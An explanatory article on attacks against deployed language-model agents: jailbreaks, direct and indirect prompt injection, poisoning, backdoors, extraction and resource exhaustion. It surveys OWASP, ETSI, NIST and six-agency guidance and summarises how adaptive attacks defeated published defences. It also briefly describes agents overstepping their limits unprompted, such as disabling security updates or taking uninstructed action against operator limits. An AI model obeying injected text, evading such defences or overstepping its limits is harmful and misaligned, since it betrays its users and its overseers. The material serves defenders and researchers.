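# Security principles for deployed language models and the attacks they address

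## How deployed language models are attacked

Security principles for deployed language models are rules for building and running software around a language model to limit the harm attackers can do with it or through it. A language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that takes in text and returns text. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems. The deployed system includes the model, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its memory, its tools and the ordinary software around them. Public bodies, standards groups and AI companies publish advice on securing such systems. Much of it is familiar from older software, such as keeping instructions apart from data, screening inputs, granting few permissions, asking a person before serious actions and vetting suppliers. Each piece of advice is meant to counter particular attacks and is hard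 to understand without knowing what they are.

The developer trains the model, the deployer builds and runs an application on it, and the user uses the application. A third party only writes content that the system reads, such as an email or a web page.

### One assistant, one stream of text

A company might give its staff an email assistant that reads a user's inbox, searches the company's shared files and sends replies. This assistant is an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model chooses which tool to use at each step until the task is done.

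Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The software first assembles a single text that starts with the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and what it must not do, followed by the employee's request. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to open the supplier's message. The software opens the message and adds it to the end of the text. The model then receives the longer text and returns a tool call to search files, and the software adds the passages it finds. In the next round, the model returns a call to send a reply, and the software sends it. Everything the model receives at one step is its context window.

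By then the context window holds the words of at least four people: the deployer, the employee, the supplier and whichever colleague wrote the file. Only the deployer and the employee should be giving the assistant instructions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many of these applications' weaknesses to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

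### Who attacks, and from where

NIST classifies attackers by what they control. A user has query access, which means he can send the system messages, read the replies and try again. In an office, that includes any employee and anyone holding an employee's password. Such an attacker may want forbidden content, the hidden instructions, a colleague's data or a tool he has no right to use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: attackers who see only the finished text, those who also see the model's output scores, and those who hold the model itself and can compute exactly how each change of input shifts the output. The third level matters for closed models too, because NIST notes that some attacks developed on a freely downloadable model also work against closed ones.

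A third-party attacker has what NIST calls resource control. Without ever logging in, he sends an email, edits a web page or gets a document into a shared folder, and waits for the assistant to retrieve it. He may want money or data, or may want the assistant to mislead its user, and the user is often the victim.

A model's supplier can alter its parameters, and a supplier of training data can alter what the model learns. Either supplier may be dishonest, or someone else may have compromised them. Outsiders can also alter training data. Publishers sometimes distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents.

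A language model can cause harm without being attacked, for example by deleting a mailbox because it misjudged its task. NIST's 2026 request lists misbehaviour by uncompromised models as a security risk in its own right, alongside hostile data and planted backdoors. Least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, limits the damage from such mistakes as well as from attacks. The attack classes below all involve hostile intent.

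### The attack classes

A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer or deployer meant it to refuse. In the office, an employee wraps a request for a convincing scam letter in a story about a novelist, and the assistant writes the letter. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) states the idea formally ("SoK", systematization of knowledge, is the security field's label for a survey). Start from a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the safety-trained model $M_a$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$, a disguise or a change of framing, and sends the result:

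$$P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M_a(P_j).$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $\text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$, that is, if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. The judge does not take $P_j$ as an input, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Under this definition, a model that answers a plainly stated harmful request shows a failure of safety training rather than a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes the same distinction. It first measures the response to the unmodified request, then how far the system's behaviour degrades when an adversarial technique transforms that request.

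Prompt injection is untrusted text that a deployed system treats as instructions. It is direct when the user supplies the text. For example, an employee might persuade an assistant that the system prompt's rule against sending mail to outside addresses no longer applies, and the assistant then sends the mail. Injection is indirect when a third party plants the text in content the system reads. An outsider might send the employee an ordinary-looking message with a hidden passage telling the assistant to find the company's bank details and mail them back. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows the hidden instructions and sends the bank details to the outsider. Moving private data out to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration.

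Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier researchers had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake's team built a chat application on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with tools similar to the office assistant's: web search, reading and sending email, an address book and a small memory. The tools returned prepared content and had no access to real systems. In one demonstration, an incoming message led the assistant to read the address book and forward the message to the contacts there, so the injection could spread from assistant to assistant like a computer worm. In another, the assistant wrote part of the injected text into its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which made the injection take effect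 again.

Greshake and colleagues also attacked real products. With Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, they hid instructions in the invisible comments of a web page that the user had open. Material that the chat interface typically filtered out got through this way. Injection also worked against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, but it was much less effective inside larger applications. These were proofs of concept on models that developers have long since replaced. They showed that such attacks are possible and how many kinds of harm they can cause, but not how often they succeed.

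Poisoning is tampering with training data, retrieved documents or memory so that the system later misbehaves. For example, an attacker might add a page with a false account number to the shared files, and the assistant would then give that number to anyone who asks where to pay the supplier. This differs from indirect injection because the system treats the planted text as a fact rather than an instruction. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger appears. For example, a model bought from a vendor might behave well until an email contains a certain phrase, and then comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. NIST reports research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training, so a deployer cannot assume that adapting a bought model removes them.

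Extraction attacks have several targets. A user may coax the assistant into revealing its system prompt, including the names of internal tools, or into reproducing a confidential contract it was only supposed to summarise. If the company trained the model on old correspondence, the right opening words may lead it to reproduce a former client's telephone number. In results NIST cites, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Certain models also revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached a detail to the wrong person. These figures predate the publication of NIST's taxonomy in March 2025 and are a poor guide to today's models. The finding that attackers extract more when they already know more seems more likely to remain true.

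An attacker can also copy a model through its interface, an attack NIST calls model extraction. A competitor could use an account on the email assistant to collect a very large number of replies and train an imitation on them. Working out the original's parameters is harder. In work NIST describes, researchers used queries alone to recover the internal width and one layer of commercial models, but most of the parameters remained unknown.

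Resource exhaustion makes the system slow, expensive or useless. An attacker can use a short passage in an email to instruct the assistant to work through a long, repetitive task before it answers, and the company pays for every step. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list of top risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has a category called "unbounded consumption".

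These classes overlap because some are defined by an attack's route and others by its result. The email that extracts the bank details, for example, is both an indirect injection (its route) and an extraction of private data (its result).

### Whose intent, whose harm

Jailbreaks and injections often use the same tricks of wording, so the text alone does not distinguish them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish them by intent: in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor turns the system away from what the user intended. Jailbreaks usually produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections hurt particular users through leaked data, altered files or unauthorised mail. The employee with the scam letter got what he wanted, and the victims are the strangers who will receive it. The employee whose assistant mailed out the bank details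 did not want them sent, and she and her employer are the victims.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is somewhat harder to apply when a user unknowingly pastes in a hostile document. Greshake and colleagues call this a user-driven injection and cite an exploit in which an attacker's website inserted instructions into text that visitors copied from it. For example, an employee might copy a paragraph from such a site and ask the assistant to tidy it up, which puts the hostile instructions in the user's own message. NIST defines indirect injection as one that works through control of resources "rather than through user-provided input", which appears to make this case direct. But NIST also says that the attacker in a direct attack is the primary user, and this user isn't attacking anyone. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) frames the question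 as whether the source of a command has authority to give it, which helps only if the source means the author of the words rather than the account that submitted them. Judged by intent and harm, the case is clearly indirect injection, because a third party defeated the user's purpose at the user's expense. A system that trusts everything in the user's turn has no protection against it.

For the other hard case, suppose the company opens the assistant to customers, who may ask about their own orders, while the system prompt reserves the refund tool for staff. A customer talks the assistant into treating him as staff and collects a refund. The attack satisfies the user's intent, so it isn't an injection as Nasr and colleagues define the term. The model's developer has no view on the company's refunds, so it is hardly a jailbreak by their definition either. The attack defeats the intent of the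 deployer, a party their two-way division leaves out.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from direct prompt injections by the objective in the user's prompt, $o_0$. Let $\mathbf{O}$ be the set of objectives that the agent may pursue in at least some context. If $o_0 \notin \mathbf{O}$, as with building a biological weapon, the attack is a jailbreak. If $o_0 \in \mathbf{O}$ but conflicts with higher-priority instructions, the attack is a direct prompt injection. A customer who tricks an assistant into issuing a refund he has no authority to order has committed a direct injection, because the assistant may issue refunds when a staff member asks. He has also made the assistant a confused deputy, the older security term for a privileged component tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The attack is also a jailbreak under the broad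 definition, which includes getting the model to do anything the deployer meant it to refuse. "Direct injection" is more useful here because it identifies what failed, the assistant's understanding of whose instructions have authority.

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, counts an attack as an injection only if there is a trusted instruction for it to override, however the attacker phrases it. If the deployer had forgotten to reserve the refund tool, the customer could have cost the company the same money by asking politely, and that would have been a failure of access control rather than an injection.

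### Where the published definitions part ways

Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Prompt injection*. His definition, as preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, covers only attacks on an application that join untrusted input to a trusted prompt. Jailbreaking, by contrast, tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. *SoK: PIAtlas* builds on a similar idea and treats the two as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other. Making a translation tool write computer code, for example, is an injection that breaks only the application's rules, while a role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak.

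OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly. The 2025 edition of its list of risks treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which the list has ranked first for three years running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also treats jailbreaking this way. OWASP's 2025 definition seems to include accidents as well, since Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* paraphrases it as saying that injection occurs when user inputs "unintentionally alter" a model's behaviour or output.

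NIST has classified jailbreaking in different ways. Willison objected that the taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* misclassified it as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both jailbreaks and direct injections under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack the primary user makes through queries. But the same edition also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, where the attacker is by definition someone other than the user. Most likely, NIST uses "jailbreaking" both for an attack by a user and for a style of wording that any attacker can use.

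The definition used determines what a test result or product claim covers. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, complains about product pages that promise protection from prompt injection without specifying whether this covers jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection. A jailbreak score does not measure resistance to injection, since an assistant could refuse every request for a scam letter and still follow an injected instruction to send the bank details to a stranger. *SoK: PIAtlas* leaves dedicated jailbreak benchmarks out of its survey because they contain no trusted instructions to override.

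## What the guidance recommends and against which attacks

Most of the advice a deployer will meet comes from two OWASP lists, a joint document from six national cyber agencies, a European standard and a series of NIST publications. None of it is law, though a regulator or customer can make any of it binding by citing it in a rule or contract.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP (2026) released its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 in early August, for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. Hundreds of security specialists contributed. OWASP is a non-profit foundation and cannot compel anyone to follow the list, but governments use its work. The six agencies, for instance, name it as a source for threat modelling, which means working out who could attack a system and how.

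Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, lists the categories in the order below, as does SC Media.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Untrusted text, images or audio that the model treats as instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data that leaks through the model's output |
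| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Tools and permissions that let a model's mistake or manipulation do damage |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models and components from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what the model learns, including during fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that cost the sender little and the deployer a lot |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that a person or another program acts on |
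| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other text the user does not see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search index that retrieves documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software that displays or runs the model's output without checking it |

Misinformation can occur without an attacker. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket about it, wasting three hours of an engineer's time.

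OWASP published the companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the list ranks risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. OWASP's older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the newer one treats it as an actor with tools and a memory. The office email assistant needs both lists because it summarises messages as a component and sends them as an actor.

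The 2026 guidance advises readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received a donated document meant to put this advice into practice, the Agent Control Standard, and that it would extend the project's advice towards enforcement while an agent is running.

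### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking rested entirely on practitioners' judgement. In 2026 OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, where vendors and researchers register flaws in particular products, and from a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for software classifiers to sort them into categories.

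Practitioners' votes and the incident data gave sharply different rankings for two categories. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. They ranked prompt injection first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

The published weights do not make it obvious how prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP averaged the ranks, with the lowest total winning:

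$$R = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,D,$$

where $V$ is a category's rank in the vote and $D$ its rank in the incident data. Prompt injection has $V = 1$ and $D \geq 11$, so $R$ is at least 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, its $R$ is 2 and it should have won.

OWASP may instead have weighted scores, such as shares of the vote. If the leading category in each source scores 1 and prompt injection scores close to 0 on incidents, prompt injection totals about 0.75. A category near the top of the incident data would overtake it with a vote score of only about 0.7, so practitioners must have preferred prompt injection by a wide margin. Alternatively, the project leaders may have used their own judgement, and Invicti does call OWASP's explanation for the low count the main reason the category kept its place.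 In both cases, prompt injection ranks first because practitioners fear it, despite incident data that favoured a lower rank.

### Why so few injections appear in the record

OWASP attributes the small number of clean prompt injection exploits in public databases to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams know the attack well and work hard against it. Invicti goes further and reads the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

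That reading is too confident. SQL injection is older, better understood and much easier to prevent, yet new cases still regularly appear in vulnerability databases. Invicti's own account also describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so good defence cannot explain the shortage of recorded exploits there. These attacks may be too new to have left many records.

Under-reporting is at least as plausible. A vulnerability database records flaws in products that many customers share. If a company connects a model to its own mailboxes and an outsider exploits the connection, there may be no product flaw to record. The company also has little reason to publicise the loss, and may not even notice it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, which found that ordinary monitoring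 of networks, devices and accounts may not capture prompt injection. Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs. These are the views of people who work on the problem, and nobody at the workshop measured how many injections go unreported.

Classification could also lower the count of injections, because the attack classes overlap. A classifier will probably file an injection by email under sensitive information disclosure if the record mentions only the leaked data, and under excessive agency if the record is mostly about the assistant's permission to send mail. Both categories ranked high in OWASP's incident data, and some of their entries may have started as injections.

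Attackers may also have had little interest, because someone who can get into a company with a stolen password has no need to experiment with hidden text. OWASP's data cannot show whether this is true, because vulnerability databases record flaws rather than attempted attacks. Counts of injections planted on public web pages are better evidence, since they do not depend on a victim noticing anything. A few pranks and crude copies would suggest low interest, whereas many skilful attempts with few known losses could mean either that defences are strong or that losses are under-reported. Web counts still miss injections sent by private email, which matter most to the office assistant.

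Of these explanations, under-reporting has the most direct support, and the low count is therefore weak evidence that a given deployer is safe.

### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that design, build or run agents. It is general advice, and the agencies disclaim liability for reliance on it.

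The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. One of the agencies' examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. In one scenario a support agent checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
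- Behaviour risks include both an agent's own misjudgements and its manipulation by others. An agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one agent's error or compromise can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out afterwards which one caused the mistake.

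An attack may exploit several of these categories of weakness at once. In the agencies' main privilege scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's authority and approves payments. This is a confused deputy attack. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action, so the attack can stay out of the incident statistics.

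The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices, arranged by stage from design to daily operation rather than by importance. Their most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice rules out the office email assistant, because a staff mailbox contains sensitive material. But the document also sets out approval rules for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

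### The ETSI standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) in 2025, is the only formal standard among the four. It succeeds a technical specification, TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) described as 13 core principles that expand into 72 trackable ones. The new standard also has 13 principles, spread over five phases from design to end of life. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard's content to a British government code of practice and to earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA.

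National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse the standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. A company does not have to comply with the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

ETSI assigns most provisions to developers, "system operators" (deployers, in the terms used here) or "data custodians", who control the data a system uses. A company that adapts a model and also runs it has the duties of both developer and operator. In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, operators shall log what the system and its users do, and should analyse those logs. They shall test a system before deployment, and should use independent testers. Human oversight is generally a recommendation, but it becomes a requirement once a company counts it as a way of controlling risk, and the company shall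 then verify the technical measures behind it.

ETSI covers the attack classes unevenly. It mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but not in the provisions, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks at all. It covers poisoning in much more detail. It requires developers who train on public data to record where they got it, because they are likely to discover poisoned material only after training, if at all. The provisions don't mention agents, but they say a system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, which plainly applies to agents.

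### NIST's taxonomy and its unfinished guidance for agents

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, whose 2025 edition supplied many of the definitions above, is a reference work for people who write standards and guidance. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition for everyone who designs, deploys, evaluates or governs these systems. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Northeastern University and the UK's AI Security Institute, are taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the final one for now. The draft uses "super intelligence" where the 2025 edition used "artificial intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term. The new term does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

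NIST has yet to publish a complete security guide for agents. Its work on them is part of an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which ExecutiveGov reports will prioritise industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The most developed part is the work on identity, which covers how an organisation knows which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's position in ten tenets. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A record that the agent cannot alter should show what it did. NIST also wants to keep what an agent may do separate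 from what it decides to try, because "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a detailed practice guide. Until then, deployers have a description of a good identity system but no instructions for building one.

A second NIST document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The document has less to do with attacks than with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action against its operator's limits. An action directed by an adversary does not count as uninstructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent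 Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent obeying an injection or a planted backdoor is following instructions, so the injection is not itself a control incident. An assistant that emails out bank details because a hostile message told it to therefore falls outside the definition, while one that does so unprompted, against its operator's rules, may fall within it. Many of the recommended controls, such as least privilege and strict lists of permitted network destinations, would apply in both cases.

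To address attacks, NIST intends to revise its general incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction, with related guidance on agents.

### Eight principles

The four sources organise their advice differently, but most of it reduces to eight principles.

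1. Separate instructions from data. The deployed system should distinguish text that has authority from text the model is only meant to read. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend an "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority among the sources in the context window, and want agents to weigh how far they can trust each source.
2. Train the model to refuse, and screen what goes in and out. The agencies recommend training on adversarial examples and filters that look for injected instructions. They say that input controls "can partially mitigate" common risks. ETSI requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs.
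3. Grant least privilege. The agencies add that software should check an agent's authority at every request, and that credentials for powerful actions should be available only when needed.
4. Control access to data, output and usage. Ordinary software limits who may query the system, what may leave it and how much computation a user can consume. OWASP recommends spending caps that take account of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because a limit on the number of requests does not stop a single very expensive one. It also tells deployers to assume that users can discover hidden context, which makes the system prompt the wrong place for a password.
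5. Isolate components from one another. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, controls on what one agent passes to the next, and no permission for an agent to write to its own logs.
6. Require human approval for serious actions, keep logs and make actions reversible. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agencies tell them not to leave that decision to the agent.
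7. Vet training data, models and tools. ETSI has developers publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so that a customer can check that a model component is authentic. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions.
8. Test the system before release and after major changes. The agencies recommend red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and tests under varied conditions, such as with other agents present.

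The table shows where the sources connect a principle to an attack. OWASP organizes its advice by risk, so it is listed beside the principle that most directly addresses each of its risk categories. NIST's entries come from the identity tenets. An empty cell means only that none of the four sources makes the connection explicitly, though broad wording elsewhere may still cover it.

| Principle | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Extraction | Resource exhaustion |
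|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate instructions from data | | ASD's ACSC | | | |
| Train to refuse, and screen | | ASD's ACSC | | | |
| Least privilege | | OWASP, ASD's ACSC, NIST | | | |
| Control data, output and usage | | NIST | ETSI | OWASP, ASD's ACSC, ETSI | OWASP, ASD's ACSC |
| Isolate components | | OWASP | | | |
| Approve, log and reverse | | | ETSI | | |
| Vet data, models and tools | | ASD's ACSC | OWASP, ETSI | | |
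| Test | | | | ETSI | |

ETSI appears under poisoning in the usage row because it recommends limiting how fast anyone can query a model, partly to stop an attacker from poisoning it rapidly. The same limits make the model harder to reverse-engineer, which accounts for one of ETSI's entries under extraction. The six agencies appear under injection in the vetting row because a malicious tool can return instructions along with its results. Their entry for least privilege refers to the confused deputy.

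The jailbreak column is empty. The six agencies name jailbreaks as a threat but recommend no particular measure against them. OWASP's entries under injection may cover some jailbreaks, since its 2025 definition of prompt injection is broad. The most likely reason for the gap is that these documents mostly address people who build and run applications, while whether a model refuses a dangerous request depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

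The row for approval, logging and reversal is nearly empty because the agencies recommend human approval mainly to guard against errors, such as an agent deleting important records, and do not tie it to a class of attack. Deployers still commonly rely on it against injection.

Testing has only one entry, although ETSI and the six agencies repeatedly ask for it. ETSI asks developers to check that users cannot reconstruct a model's training data or private workings from its output. Neither ETSI's standard nor the agencies set a pass mark, so deployers must still decide what result is good enough.

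## How defences are tested, and why fixed tests mislead

Researchers can test a principle such as least privilege only through defences that implement it, each tested on a particular model with particular tasks and attacks. A principle has empirical support when defences built on it stop attacks that would otherwise succeed, keep doing so against attackers who know the defence and work hard to get round it, and leave the system useful. One failed implementation is weak evidence against a principle, but the principle is in doubt if several quite different implementations fail in the same way.

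### Success, usefulness and the attacker's budget

Researchers calculate the attack success rate either per attempt or per scenario, counting a scenario as a success if any attempt in it works. Suppose an outsider sends the office email assistant ten hostile messages in each of ten scenarios, and one message in each scenario works. The success rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario. The rate per scenario matters more to a deployer when a single leak is enough to do the damage, while the rate per attempt better indicates how long the attacker will need.

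A low attack success rate does not always mean that the defence worked. An assistant that never opens messages resists every injection they contain, and so does one too weak to carry out a three-step theft. Testers therefore count how many ordinary tasks the system still completes and how often it raises false alarms. They also need to test the system without the defence to tell how much of the resistance comes from the model.

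The result also depends on what the attacker can see and how many tries they get. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, gives the attacker 200 runs per scenario, a description of that defence and a summary of which tool calls it blocked. Other recent tests allow between 10 and 800 tries.

Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues trace this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Researchers also assume that the attacker does not have the passwords or keys, which the owner can replace after a leak. A design is much harder to replace, and the design of a language-model defence is often published in a paper. Fixed attacks are taken from an existing set, while adaptive attacks are revised to get past a particular defence.

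### AgentDojo, a test environment

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built one of the most widely used environments for testing agents against injection. It simulates an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Agents have 74 tools for reading and changing what is there. The environment has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it pairs every goal with every task in the same setting:

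$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629 \text{ security cases.}$$

The current version has over 900, according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In one test case, the user asks how many appointments he has today, and the attacker wants the agent to send him a security code from the user's inbox. The test puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write it and the agent will read it during the user's task, such as in a calendar event's description. When the agent stops, ordinary software checks whether the answer was right and whether the security code left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

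AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

In the early results, attack success rates depended heavily on details of the test. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, a standard attack text succeeded in about 46% of cases, but only in about 23% if it addressed the model by the wrong name. In the Slack workspace, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, the success rate was 92%. One attack goal in the travel tests never succeeded, because it required two unrelated malicious actions and the agent often completed only one.

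Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any one attack. They meant researchers to add new attacks to their test environment, but many developers of defences ran the attacks that came with it and reported those results. By mid-2025 those attacks no longer worked on leading models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, so it had become easy to report an attack success rate near zero.

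### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. Prompting defences add markers, reminders or protective wording to the context window. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters are separate models that screen inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test phrase.

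Each attack repeats the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, and the researchers found them so unreliable that they used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model makes five tries per session over 32 sessions, and training then shifts it towards whatever scored well. The search method keeps a pool of candidates. One language model rewrites the promising ones, another grades the results, and the search stops after 800 queries. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

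| Family | Defence | Protects against | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | 1% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Injection | 4% | 99% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Injection | 2% | 96% |
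| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injection | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

An empty cell means that Nasr and colleagues state no comparable rate for a fixed attack. The tests and underlying models differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching ran on top of Meta SecAlign, the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B. Meta SecAlign's developers reported its 2% rate, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5%.

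The most instructive attacks presented the malicious step as something the user's task required. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, which helps little when the malicious step appears to serve that request. Filters also have trouble detecting the planted text because it reads like routine office administration. MELON runs the model a second time with a substitute request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. An attacker who knew this could write instructions that applied only in the first run.

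Results depend heavily on the underlying model. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in none on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed test therefore could not have detected any benefit from adding defences to GPT-5 Mini, where the attack also failed every time with each of them. The adaptive search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard, 69% with prompt sandwiching, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting.

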